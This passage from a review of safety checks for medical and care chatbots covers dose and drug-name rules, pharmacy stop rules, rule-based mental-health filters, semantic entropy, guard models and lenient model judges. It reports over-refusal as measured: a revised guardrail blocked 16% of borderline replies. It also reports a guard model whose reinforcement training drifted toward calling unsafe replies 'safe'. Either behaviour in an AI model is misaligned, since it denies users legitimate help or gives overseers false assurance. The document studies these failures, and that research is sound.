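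The paper says that the framework gives no absolute guarantee. If the software can't detect distress, a constraint that depends on distress can fail without anyone noticing. The paper also says that its deployments don't show that the observer works better than other methods.

### Small talk, autism training and a school

The first use was small talk, with GPT-3.5 as the base model. The observer checked replies for length, tone, specificity, coherence and unrequested offers of help. It checked 250 replies in 50 text conversations, let 106 through with a correction for later turns, and sent 14 back for rewriting. Ramnauth and colleagues limited rewrites, partly at random, to avoid delays. That is reasonable for small talk, but in a conversation about medicines the daughter would see the faulty reply before the correction took effect.

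People preferred the supervised version. Of 25 volunteers who talked with a small robot, 21 were dissatisfied with the plain model, with comments such as "like speaking to a wall", while 23 described the supervised replies with words such as relevant or natural. Another 100 people watched online clips of both versions and rated the supervised robot 1.0 to 1.8 points higher on ten-point scales. These results concern the quality of small talk, so they are weak evidence about safety.

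The second deployment was in people's homes. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2025), in *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD*, studied 25 autistic adults, ten of whom lived with caregivers. Over about nine sessions each, they had 2,114 conversations in total with the robot, which gave them feedback afterwards. From the first session to the last, the share of conversations that participants started themselves rose from 34% to 64%, and the share of turns in which they made eye contact rose from 24% to 51%. Because all 25 used the robot and the eye contact was with the robot, some of the gain may reflect growing familiarity with it.

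The robot's turns became longer over the sessions even though brevity was one of the constraints, so the observer didn't hold length constant. The participants' turns lengthened too, so the longer replies may have suited them. The observer also couldn't supply knowledge the robot lacked. For example, when one man mentioned feeding his cat, Cheddar, the robot started asking about cheeses.

In the home, software also decided whether the robot should talk at all. The robot skipped its planned chat if the camera detected two or more people and the sound suggested a live conversation rather than a television. Care homes would need a similar check, because a device that starts discussing a resident's medication in front of visitors breaches privacy however well it words the reply.

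The third deployment was in an American public school, in a room where staff take children who are too upset to stay in class. The robot ran there for a month without an operator, offering breathing exercises, small talk, drawing and storytelling. Ramnauth and colleagues describe the design and its lessons in a 2026 paper, but they don't report the number of participants or give figures on whether the children calmed down faster. The team found that a model's usual helpfulness could be a problem, because questions and detailed answers put more demands on an upset child. The constraints therefore favoured short sentences, slow pacing and sometimes silence. The robot also had to interrupt children who were stuck on one subject, which most chatbots should avoid doing.

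Each activity in the school had its own observer, and a higher-level observer controlled when activities started, stopped or switched. Home care could use the same arrangement. A top-level program would switch the daughter's conversation to the double-dose state machine as soon as screening detected her message, and would return it to free conversation only after a pharmacist or nurse had taken over. A chat about her mother's garden could run under a much less restrictive observer.

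## Checking the drafted reply against explicit rules

After the model drafts a reply, ordinary software can check the draft against written rules before anyone sees it. The check works the same way whether a fault in the draft came from a bad passage in the knowledge base or from a caregiver who kept pressing the model.

### Comparing names with a trusted list

The simplest rule compares the draft with a list. Hakim and colleagues needed such a rule because their model made many mistakes when it translated side-effect reports. In their 2024 preprint, drug-safety experts reviewed 210 translations, found a wrong drug name or wrong information about a drug in about 60%, and judged only 35% clinically accurate. The model was small and is now old, so current models probably do much better.

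The team treated an invented drug name as a "never event", a term from hospital safety for a serious mistake that proper safeguards should always prevent. Such an error could lead reviewers to blame the wrong medicine for an injury. The hard guardrail compares the drug names in the original report and its translation, using a dictionary that links brand names to generic ones so that either can match the other. If a name has no match, the report goes to a person or a correction step.

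In a random sample of 20 reports, this guardrail flagged every invented drug name, but the sample is too small to establish that the check never fails. It missed misspellings when a translation also spelled the same drug correctly elsewhere, because the correct spelling was enough for a match. The method worked badly for the names of side effects, leaving many unmatched even in human translations, perhaps because patients and doctors describe side effects in ordinary words that a medical dictionary doesn't list.

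The two soft guardrails gave weaker results. One flags incoming documents that probably aren't side-effect reports by measuring how close each is in meaning to the most similar reports in the training data. To test it, the researchers mixed in 25 texts that didn't belong, including 14 Wikipedia articles and seven fake reports. The AUROC was only 0.80, where 1 would mean perfect separation.

The other soft guardrail highlights the words the model was most uncertain about. Average uncertainty was higher in the translations that experts judged accurate than in the inaccurate ones, the opposite of what would be expected if uncertainty pointed to errors. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may have been most confident in the cases it was most likely to get wrong. A reviewer who skipped the reports with little highlighting would therefore have missed many of the inaccurate translations.

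### Checking a dose

Checking a dose requires arithmetic as well as looking items up in a list. The software has to convert tablets into milligrams and then check at least three limits: the size of a single dose, the time since the last one, and the total over the past 24 hours. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes these limits from American product labels. For Extra Strength Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, the label allows two 500 mg tablets every six hours and no more than six tablets in 24 hours.

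Suppose a man took two tablets at 8 am, 2 pm and 8 pm, and asks at 2 am whether he can take two more. The 1,000 mg dose is within the limit for a single dose, and six hours have passed since his last one. But it would bring his 24-hour total to 4,000 mg, and the label's maximum is 3,000 mg. He has to wait until 8 am, when the first dose no longer counts towards the 24-hour total.

Language models often miss one of the limits on a drug's dose. When someone asked whether 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day was safe, GPT-4o-mini approved it because the daily total came to 4,000 mg, a commonly quoted maximum, even though each dose was twice the single-dose limit. Kousar and colleagues asked eight models 114 questions about prohibited doses, and the models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses.

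Replacing the model with fixed rules did not solve the problem. The team also built a checker that used text patterns to find the drug, dose and timing in each question, and then applied the label's rules. It could process only 38 of the benchmark's 230 questions, and it got 13 of those right. It failed mostly because it couldn't extract the timing from the way people write. It also had no rule on the size of a single dose, so it could not have caught the 2,000 mg error that way. A home-care system would have an easier task if it took past doses from a medication record with separate fields for time and amount.

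A dose can also be within the label's limits and still be wrong for the patient. In *MedGuardBench*, Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) give the example of 400 mg of ibuprofen, which is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who has poor kidney function or takes warfarin. They trained guard models to label prescriptions as safe or unsafe. Models trained with the patient's profile were 12 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the same models trained without it.

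Fixed rules can cover known drug interactions. *MedRule-KG* (2025) stores facts such as whether one drug blocks the enzyme that breaks down another, which can make the second drug build up in the body. If the model's answer breaks a rule, the software overrides it. The software also changes "unsafe" to "safe" when neither of its two danger rules applies, so it could cancel a correct warning about an interaction that the rules don't cover. In a care setting, it would be safer to let such a check add warnings but never remove them.

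The check also needs a clear scope. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system that compares the drugs in a text with the patient's condition. For example, loperamide is unsuitable for infectious diarrhoea, so the system should not translate advice to take it for diarrhoea with a fever unless it adds a warning. At first the system refused educational tasks just because they mentioned drugs. The developers fixed this by limiting the check to texts that tell someone what to take, such as prescriptions and discharge handouts.

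### Stop rules in an online pharmacy

Evidence from live use supports a system that combines a model with rules of this kind. When a doctor's prescription reaches a pharmacy, a technician usually retypes the directions for the patient. A mistake can be fatal if, for example, the label tells a patient who should take methotrexate once a week to take it once daily.

Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe a system at Amazon Pharmacy, MEDIC, that suggests the directions. A small language model extracts the dose, route and frequency from the doctor's text, and code assembles them into a sentence. The system makes no suggestion in any of five situations:

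- A detail conflicts with the pharmacy's drug catalogue.
- The text gives more than one value for the same detail.
- There is a dose but no verb, such as "take".
- The frequency is missing.
- The medicine is a tablet or capsule and the dose is missing.

During the live test, near-misses fell by 33%. A near-miss here is an error that someone caught before the medicine reached the patient, so the figure leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

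In a separate test on 1,200 past prescriptions, MEDIC produced fewer near-misses than a model trained on 1.5 million examples because MEDIC's stop rules kept it from making suggestions on the difficult prescriptions. A technician then had to handle those without a suggestion. The other model had no stop rules and produced about 1.5 times as many near-misses as MEDIC overall, but only 0.58 times as many on the roughly 80% of prescriptions for which MEDIC made a suggestion. Adding the same stop rules to this more accurate model might have led to fewer near-misses than either system produced.

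### Four checks for mental-health replies

A pharmacy has a catalogue to check against, but no catalogue lists the right replies to someone in distress. Lyu and colleagues therefore tried to turn clinicians' judgement into rules. Their two clinicians were doctoral trainees in clinical psychology and members of the research team. The team drafted four checks from published guidelines, and the trainees corrected and finalised them:

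- **Crisis number.** If the message shows a crisis, or the conversation concerns self-harm, the reply must contain 988 or 911, the American crisis and emergency numbers.
- **Referral.** If the person's distress, or its effect on daily life, is moderate or worse, the reply must suggest a licensed professional. This also applies in a crisis.
- **Medication.** The reply must not name a medicine and also give a dose or an instruction for taking it.
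- **Non-reinforcement.** If the conversation concerns self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numeric target or approve of the behaviour.

The last check would have applied to Tessa's advice on calorie deficits. It would also stop a reply containing the warning "1,200 calories is too low", because the trainees decided to count every calorie figure for now.

Writing the rules down exposed disagreements. In a pilot, the trainees agreed least on when a reply needed a crisis number. One message about self-injury showed why, since the draft rule didn't say whether it covered people who hurt themselves without wanting to die. One trainee settled the question in writing, and the rule now requires a crisis number for self-injury but not for disordered eating alone. The two trainees labelled 94 messages, and in 52 cases where they differed, the more experienced trainee's label was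 used. A different pair of clinicians might have produced different rules.

The software applies the checks in three steps. First, a fact extractor answers 16 set questions about the exchange. Seven concern the user's message, such as whether it mentions a means of suicide, and nine concern the reply, such as whether it names a medicine. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, answers 15 of the questions, and a text search for 988 or 911 answers the remaining one.

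Ordinary code then applies the four checks to the 16 answers. It lets the reply through, adds a line suggesting the user consult a professional, or replaces the reply with a fixed message. It also records which check applied and which facts triggered it.

### One exchange, fact by fact

In plain logic, the medication check reads:

```
BLOCK if  medicine named  AND  (dose given OR instruction given)
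```

Suppose a woman writes, "I've felt flat for weeks and the sertraline isn't helping." Sertraline is an antidepressant. The model drafts: "That sounds draining. Try taking your sertraline in the morning instead, and mention this to your doctor." The extractor might report these facts:

| Fact | Answer |
|---|---|
| Any sign of a crisis in the message | No |
| Level of distress | Moderate |
| Conversation about self-harm or disordered eating | No |
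| Reply suggests a professional | Yes |
| Reply names a medicine | Yes |
| Reply gives a dose | No |
| Reply gives an instruction for taking it | Yes |

There is no crisis, so the reply needs no crisis number. Moderate distress calls for a referral, and the reply includes one. The non-reinforcement check doesn't apply. For the medication check, "yes AND (no OR yes)" evaluates to yes, so the code blocks the reply.

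If the draft said "your tablets" instead of "your sertraline", the instruction would be the same, but the reply would pass the medication check. The software would be applying the written rule correctly, because the rule exempts an instruction that names no medicine. "Skip tonight's tablet" would also pass as a reply to the daughter's question about her mother's blood thinner. One fix would be to count a medicine as named if either the user or the reply has named it.

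### What the proof covers

Rules can also contradict each other, especially after several rounds of edits. To guard against this, Lyu and colleagues used a solver program called Z3. The team states a property that the rules should have, and Z3 searches for any combination of facts that would violate it. If Z3 shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

Z3 proved seven properties in this way. One is that severity never reaches the crisis level unless the message contains a sign of crisis. Another is that a conversation about disordered eating never triggers the crisis-number check while severity is below the crisis level. A separate program then went through all 393,216 valid combinations of facts and confirmed that each leads to exactly one outcome and that a reply passes only when no check applies. The solver takes seconds, so the team can repeat the proofs whenever a clinician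 changes a rule. When the guardrail is running, ordinary code evaluates the rules without the solver.

These proofs do not reveal the gap with "your tablets", because Z3 tests only the properties that someone has thought to state. They also don't check whether the extracted facts are correct. If the extractor overlooks an instruction in a reply, the code applies the rule to incorrect information and passes the reply. Nobody knows how often this happens, because the trainees labelled users' messages and not the chatbot's replies, which leaves eight of the nine facts about the reply with no human label to compare against.

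The text search doesn't need a language model, but it would pass a reply that said "You don't need to call 988" and fail one that correctly gave a British user the number 999.

The same weakness appears when a language model writes the rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that translates clinical guidelines into formal rules and uses Z3 to find conflicts between them. An expert checked 565 of these rules and found 23 cases where the system had got a drug wrong, for example by confusing one diabetes drug with another in the same family. Z3's reasoning about such a rule can be valid but concern the wrong drug.

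### The rules compared with a model judge

A simpler approach is to use a model judge, a language model that is given the written rules and asked whether the reply breaks any of them. Lyu and colleagues used the same Llama model as the judge in a test on 294 conversations from Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues' study of crisis messages, and compared its verdicts with the outcomes from applying the rules. The outcomes matched in only 104 conversations (35.4%).

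| Measure | Fixed rules | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with 988 or 911 that the method marked as lacking a crisis number | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| False alarms about a missing crisis number | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
| Missing crisis numbers that the method overlooked | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Blocked replies in conversations chosen as plainly harmless | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Outcomes that changed between runs with random sampling | 37 of 294 | 30 of 294 |
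| Time per conversation | 14.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

In 54 of the 55 cases in the first row, the same model correctly reported that the reply contained a crisis number when its task was only to extract facts. It could find the number but didn't use that fact when it judged the whole rule. The judge also often misapplied the non-reinforcement check. It reported violations in 106 conversations, but of the 20 that Lyu and colleagues examined, 19 contained neither a numeric target nor approval of the behaviour.

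The comparison on crisis numbers is uneven, because the rules had the result of the text search and the judge did not. A developer could easily give a judge the same result. But when the team overrode the judge's output where it wrongly called for a number, and combined its answers the same way as the rules, agreement rose only to 41.5%.

The false alarms and misses are more informative than the low agreement between the methods, because they are measured against the trainees' labels and so can show which method is right. The judge raised clearly fewer false alarms. Both methods had the same number of misses, but a required number was missing in only 13 cases, so this is weak evidence that they are equally good at catching such omissions.

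Explicit rules let a developer trace a mistake. Lyu and colleagues could attribute all 37 of the rules' changed outcomes to particular facts, but none of the judge's 30. This should make errors easier to correct, although no study has yet tested whether an independent auditor finds more errors with these records.

### The cost of failing closed

The extractor can also mark a value as uncertain, in which case the software fills in the more cautious option. It treats an uncertain sign of crisis as present, an uncertain level of distress as high, and an uncertain referral as missing.

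To measure over-refusal, Lyu and colleagues generated replies to 500 borderline prompts from Health-ORSC-Bench. They checked the replies before and after a revision that changed the rules and reworded the extractor's questions. The share of blocked replies rose from 6.0% to 16.0%.

The same revision had looked like a reasonable trade-off on the messages that the trainees had labelled. The software correctly found no crisis in 60.5% of the messages for which they didn't consider a crisis number relevant, up from 27.6%. Its detection rate for the other labelled messages fell from 94.4% to 83.3%.

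Because the facts were recorded separately, the team could find out what had gone wrong. When they applied the new rules to the old facts, only one of the 500 outcomes changed, so most of the increase came from the reworded questions. In 56 cases the extractor could no longer determine whether the user was in acute distress, and the software blocked all 56 replies.

Far more often, the software took the milder step of adding a line that suggested a professional. It did this to 364 replies, 359 of them because the extractor hadn't graded the user's distress or its effect on daily life. The extractor's instructions didn't specify whether a lack of evidence should count as "none" or "can't tell", so clearer instructions might remove many of these additions. Only 56 of the 500 replies passed unchanged, a different 56 from those blocked for uncertain distress.

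The team also worked out what two other policies would have done with the same facts:

| When the extractor can't tell | Replies let through | Replies blocked | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the cautious value | 420, of which 364 with an added referral | 80 | 0 |
| Assume there is no problem | 476, of which 5 with an added referral | 24 | 0 |
| Ask a person to review | 56 | 13 | 431 |

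Few services could have a person review 86% of conversations. Assuming there is no problem could let a crisis through, though it looks much more practical. Lyu and colleagues have no evidence on whether the cautious policy catches any crisis that the other policies would miss. They showed the drawbacks to the two trainees, who chose to keep the cautious policy.

Lyu and colleagues write that the guardrail is not ready for users because so few replies passed unchanged. Two other reasons to wait are that the added referral line and the fixed messages are placeholders nobody has evaluated, and that the tests covered only single exchanges. If a danger becomes clear only over several messages, the extractor may report with high confidence that there is none, and failing closed doesn't help in that case.

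### Replies that pass every rule

A reply can have its facts right, obey every rule and still be dangerous. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) tests a guardrail with 15 fixed rules. With each draft, the model must fill in a form stating what kind of reply it is, such as general education or a treatment recommendation. One rule bars treatment recommendations and diagnoses from replies to patients. Another searches the text for specific doses or prescribing language that don't fit the stated kind, in case the model has mislabelled the reply.

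If a draft breaks a rule, the software usually prompts the model to repair it, up to twice. If that fails, the user gets a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider". In 2,935 scenarios based on real hospital visits, no reply from Llama 3.1 70B that broke a rule reached the user.

An emergency physician then reviewed 50 of the final outputs without knowing which ones the guardrail had stopped. Of the 30 replies that had passed, the physician rated five as potentially harmful, two of them at the most severe level. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug. None of the 20 fixed messages that replaced stopped replies was harmful, but all of them lacked critical information. One reviewer's ratings of 30 replies can't give a precise rate of harm, but five potentially harmful replies are far too many to dismiss.

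More rules could catch some of these errors. An interaction check or a comparison with the patient's record might have caught the unsuitable drug. A missed neurological emergency is harder to catch, because the reply may contain no forbidden phrase or number, and the error is in what the model concluded from the symptoms.

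## Checking the drafted reply with a second model or a measure of doubt

Written rules work when a fault has a recognisable form, such as a dose or a missing phone number, but many faults have none. For example, the draft might tell the daughter that one extra tablet of her mother's blood thinner is "rarely anything to worry about". This gives no dose or instruction, but it could stop her from ringing the pharmacist. Nobody can list every sentence that is too reassuring, or every detail that a summary could get wrong about a patient. Developers therefore add checks that compare the draft with a source, measure how much the model's answers vary, or ask another model to judge the draft. These checks can catch faults that the rules don't cover, but they also introduce new kinds of mistakes.

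### Testing each claim against a record

A summary of a hospital stay can be right in 28 statements and wrong in two, so a single verdict on the whole text is of little use. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, check each statement separately against the patient's own record:

1. A language model splits the text into simple claims, such as "The patient has a history of lung disease".
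2. The same model splits every note in the record into facts, which the software stores in a searchable list.
3. For each claim, the software retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 of them.
4. The model then acts as a judge. It marks the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed, and gives a reason.

In one example, VeriFact split a summary about a 77-year-old man into 30 claims and found support for 27. It rejected the claim that doctors had inserted a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, since the nurses' notes gave a planned procedure as the reason. A list of drug names or banned phrases could not have caught that error.

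To test the system, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements about 100 intensive-care patients, with three clinicians labelling each statement. The work took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. At that rate, one clinician would need over an hour to check a 30-statement summary by hand.

On summaries written by a language model, VeriFact matched the clinicians' combined verdict for 88.8% of single claims, while the clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5%. For whole sentences, the figures were 92.7% and 84.7%. The paper's abstract compares the 92.7% for sentences with the 88.5% for claims, and suggests that VeriFact outperforms the average clinician. Even a like-for-like comparison overstates VeriFact's advantage, because the combined verdict comes mostly from a majority vote, which filters out individual slips. A clinician would therefore probably match the combined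 verdict more often than they would match a colleague.

The high agreement also depends on the many claims that were plainly supported. For claims in these summaries that at least one clinician had marked as not supported, agreement between the clinicians fell to 34%. The reference labels are therefore unreliable for doubtful claims, which are the ones a guardrail is meant to catch.

The final version of the study appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) have since released the data as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, with verdicts from newer judge models, so that other teams can compare their checkers on the same patients.

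Claim checking goes wrong in several ways. Splitting a text into claims can produce claims that make no sense. One summary listed several scans and normal findings, and the model produced the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which such a scan can't show. The check also can't detect omissions, because a missing warning produces no claim to test. And VeriFact treats the record as true, so if the care plan still lists a tablet that the mother stopped taking in spring, the check will approve a reply that repeats it.

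New information causes the opposite error, a false alarm. Doctors who write summaries know things that aren't in the notes, and VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians on those summaries was only 79.2%, even after the two negative verdicts were merged into one. A nurse who adds what the family has just said on the phone would set off the same false alarms.

A reply can also be wrong for the person asking even if every claim in it is true. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) uses the case of a 23-year-old woman who asks whether retinoid treatment for acne is safe. Retinoids can cause severe birth defects, so the answer depends on whether she might become pregnant. If she hasn't mentioned this, checking the reply's claims won't reveal it. The study therefore also illustrates how a model could help her rewrite the question to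 include the facts that matter for safety.

### Measuring doubt by asking several times

When there is no record or guideline to compare the reply with, the software can put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and see whether the answers agree. The software needs to compare the meaning of the answers, because "ring the pharmacist" and "call the chemist" give the same advice in different words.

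Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, solved this by grouping the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each one implies the other, and a language model makes that comparison. The software then calculates the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

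*H* = −Σ *p*(*g*) log₂ *p*(*g*)

In the simplest version, *p*(*g*) is the share of the answers that fall in group *g*. Suppose the home-care assistant drafts five answers to the question about tonight's tablet:

| Answer | Group |
|---|---|
| "Ring the pharmacist before she takes any more." | A |
| "Call a pharmacist before the next tablet." | A |
| "Before she has another one, speak to the pharmacist." | A |
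| "Skip tonight's tablet." | B |
| "Give it as usual." | C |

The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.442 + 0.464 + 0.464, or about 1.37. It would be 0 if all five answers agreed and 2.32 if all five differed. The developer sets a limit above which the assistant withholds the draft and gives the pharmacist's phone number.

The method suits facts that the model never properly learned. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model for a birthday three times and got three different dates, the entropy was the maximum possible for three answers. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a measure based on the model's uncertainty about wording. That difference may help explain why the word-by-word highlighting in Hakim and colleagues' translations misled reviewers.

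Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy*, using questions from British specialist exams in obstetrics and gynaecology. The AUROC was 0.76 for entropy over meanings and 0.62 for a measure of wording. But the step that groups answers by meaning succeeded in only 30% of cases. Deciding whether two clinical answers mean the same thing is hard, and an error changes the entropy score.

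The method's main weakness is that it misses errors the model makes consistently. If a model learned outdated advice, such as ciprofloxacin for traveller's diarrhoea, all five answers may recommend it. They then form one group with a share of 1, and because the logarithm of 1 is 0, the entropy is 0, the same score as if all five were correct. More samples don't help, because they repeat the same mistake. A low score shows only that the model is consistent, so the developer needs other evidence that it is correct.

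The method can also raise false alarms. If a carer asks how to get a reluctant father to wash, the model may give five different suggestions, all sensible, and the entropy will be at its maximum. The method works best for questions with one short right answer, which are less common in social care than in a medical exam.

### LingSante MedGuard

A guard model gives a verdict directly, but general-purpose ones have had little training in judging whether a drug suits a patient. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained for medicine. It takes a drafted reply, whatever is known about the patient, and the standard to apply, which can concern safety, compliance with professional rules, or ethics. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" with a reason. If missing information leaves a serious doubt, it should return "unsafe".

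The team first trained a general teacher model and six specialists. The specialists apply written rules, check calculations, detect invented statements, search for medical evidence, locate the faulty sentence, and read values from reports and images. A single student model then learned from all seven, first by copying their worked answers and then by writing its own, which the relevant teacher scored word by word. Only the student runs when the system is in use, which keeps the cost down.

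One of the team's examples shows the kind of error the check is meant to catch. A reply recommends a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and cites an American guideline. The patient's LDL cholesterol is 195, but the guideline's recommendation excludes people above 190. The statin may well be right for this patient, but the cited guideline doesn't support it. A check that only confirmed the guideline exists would have passed the reply.

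The accompanying benchmark, LingSante MedGuardBench, contains 14,588 replies across 11 subsets, in matched pairs of one safe and one unsafe reply. It is separate from Khosravi and colleagues' prescription benchmark, which has almost the same name. The scores below are F1 out of 100, which falls when a guard misses unsafe replies or flags safe ones. Because half the replies are unsafe, random guessing would score about 50.

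| Model used as the guard | All 11 subsets | Eight text-only subsets | Drug interactions | Drugs unsuitable for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingSante MedGuard 4B | 82.3 | 80.4 | 58.3 | 59.0 |
| LingSante MedGuard 9B | 82.4 | 80.3 | 58.2 | 59.8 |
| LingSante MedGuard 27B | 87.4 | 86.5 | 59.1 | 63.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.8 | 84.5 | 57.2 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.3 | 79.2 | 47.8 | 58.3 |
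| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | not tested | 64.8 | 49.3 | 59.5 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | not tested | 53.8 | 50.0 | 49.7 |

The labels 4B, 9B and 27B give the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Medical training helps, since the smallest version beats two general guard models that are two to five times its size. But every model in the table performs close to chance on drug interactions, even though the team had built 16,000 training examples for that task, so a home-care company should leave interactions to a drug database.

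Two further tests concern false medical statements, and the model could search a medical knowledge base in both. In one, it judges whether each of 706 answers contains a serious error. The other has 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and the model has to notice when none of the options is correct. The 4B version averaged 73.9% accuracy across the two, up from 60.3% before the medical training, but it still got about one verdict in four wrong.

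Training can also make a guard too ready to call replies safe. When the LingSante team trained the 4B model with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts, it drifted towards answering "safe", and its score on drug interactions fell from 57.2 to 14.6. An operator would have seen fewer alarms and might have mistaken that for an improvement.

Other recent systems divide the work rather than giving it all to one model. The technical report describes two of them. A telemedicine guardrail by Shi and colleagues (2026) extracts medical claims and checks them against a knowledge base. In *MedGuards* (2026), separate agents detect, locate and correct errors.

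### RubRIX and the second draft

Most of these checks would pass a reply that is accurate but cold. *RubRIX* (Goel, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a rubric for replies to people who look after someone with dementia. Clinicians helped to develop it from 152 carers' questions and language models' replies to them. The rubric has 29 yes-or-no questions in five groups, and a model judge, GPT-5-nano, answers all of them for each draft. The judge also quotes the faulty passages and makes three recommendations. The model that wrote the draft then revises it using this feedback.

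Goel and colleagues tried it with six models on more than 20,000 posts from two online communities, one for dementia carers and one for carers in general. The table shows the smallest and largest reductions in each type of risk across the six models after one revision.

| Type of risk | Example of a fault | Dementia carers | Carers in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Passing over a sign of distress | 65–99% | 23–100% |
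| Bias and stigma | Comparing people with dementia to children | 83–100% | 77–100% |
| Inaccurate information | Saying that a medicine is safe to stop suddenly | 58–98% | 65–99% |
| Uncritical affirmation | Agreeing that a patient is being difficult on purpose | 76–100% | 78–100% |
| Overconfidence | Naming the stage of dementia from one behaviour | 76–100% | 74–100% |

The paper reports an overall reduction of 45–98%, but its detailed results for carers in general include smaller reductions of 36% for Qwen3-4B and 25% for Medichat. The figures are also not entirely consistent, because three models' overall reductions for dementia carers were 51–54%, below the lowest figure for any single type of risk. The figures are more useful for comparing types of risk than as precise measurements.

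The best models' first drafts had few faults. GPT-4o-mini's first drafts broke about 1.3 of the 29 criteria on average, and its revisions broke about one criterion in every 31 replies. However, the judge that scored the revisions had also told the model what to change, so part of the gain comes from the model having seen that judge's comments.

Three of the authors reviewed the judge's assessments of 150 replies and accepted 133, and two clinicians on the team accepted 94.7% of those they looked at. But these reviewers were shown the judge's verdict and asked whether it was reasonable, so they could more easily overlook a fault the judge had missed than someone assessing the reply from scratch.

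The clinicians also compared 50 first drafts with their revisions and found "modest yet consistent" improvements in tone and in the acknowledgement of distress, a more restrained verdict than the percentages. In one important case, a carer had mentioned that her father, who was in pain from a back injury, spoke of wanting to kill himself. GPT-4o-mini's first draft responded favourably to the idea of doubling his painkillers and described types of catheter. The revision addressed the threat of suicide and warned against raising the dose without medical advice. A rubric can make a model address a subject, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. In another case, MedAlpaca's revision referred to a "sunshine list" that would earn a patient more privileges at a care facility, and the clinicians suspected that no such list exists.

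### Judges that approve too much

RubRIX depends on a model judge, and there is good evidence that such judges are too lenient. In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 mental-health professionals to rate answers to 100 real questions from an online counselling forum. Therapists had written some of the answers and language models had written the others, and the professionals didn't know which were which. Nine language models then rated the same answers with the same criteria.

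Most of the judges gave higher scores than the professionals, often full marks for factual accuracy. All nine gave every source of answers the best possible rating on harmful or dismissive language, including where professionals had objected. The researchers also checked whether the judges picked out the sentences that at least two professionals had flagged. Most judges found none of the harmful or factually wrong sentences, and a few found some of the unauthorised medical advice.

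In a harder test, ten professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke specific faults, such as recommending a drug or guessing at a diagnosis. Five other professionals marked whether each of 1,080 replies contained the fault. The model judges received more help than in the first test, including a definition of the fault and an example, but the best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached an F1 of only 0.50. GPT-5, whose ranking of the answers in the first test had been closest to the professionals', scored 0.49.

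The professionals applied a strict standard. They counted suggestions such as mindfulness exercises as medical advice, and flagged the human therapists' answers for it more often (17%) than any model's, so some of what the judges missed is debatable. All the judges also date from 2025 or earlier. But other work has also found judges too lenient. The judge in Mishra and colleagues' test with caregivers missed failures too, and *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026), which compared four judges with human experts over 70,000 ratings, found that the judges systematically rated replies too highly. They were reliable on how informative a reply was and how much guidance it gave, but less reliable on safety, which is what a guardrail needs to assess.

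To address this, developers can ask narrower questions, as Goel and colleagues do with their rubric and Lyu and colleagues do with their fact extractor. They can also train the judge on matched pairs that differ in one fault, as the LingSante team did, so that fluent wording alone isn't enough to pass. Li, Yao and colleagues have released their professionals' ratings and marked passages for training better detectors. If a judge scores all replies too high, developers can raise the pass mark, but this doesn't help with faults the judge fails to detect.

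All of these assume that professionals agree on what the judge should learn. In CounselBench they mostly did, with agreement of at least 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But Stanford (2026) describes research on disagreement among the experts whom AI companies hire to rate mental-health replies. The researchers want developers to use that disagreement in training instead of averaging the ratings. A care provider could apply the same idea by sending a reply to a person for review when professionals would be likely to disagree about it.

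### Cost and delay

The four methods differ greatly in how much extra computing they need. For a reply that contains ten claims, the minimum is roughly this:

| Method | Extra work for one reply |
|---|---|
| Claim checking | One run to split the reply, then ten searches and ten verdicts |
| Repeated samples | Four more drafts, and up to 20 comparisons to group five answers by meaning |
| Guard model | One run, plus any searches |
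| Rubric and revision | One run for the judge and one for the new draft, or three if the judge checks the revision |

Much of this work can run in parallel, so the waiting time grows more slowly than the cost, but the model can't revise the reply until it has the judge's comments. The software must also process the whole record before it can check claims, and Chung and colleagues ran their models on a machine with four data-centre graphics cards.

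Most chatbots show a reply word by word as the model writes it, but if the finished draft has to be checked, the daughter sees nothing until the check is complete. A ten-second wait may be acceptable for a discharge summary that a doctor will read in the afternoon, but too long for someone with a worrying question about her mother. A company could run a small guard model on every reply and check claims only in replies that mention a medicine or the care plan. A fixed reply to double-dose messages needs none of these checks and can appear at once.

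## Checking an action before it is carried out

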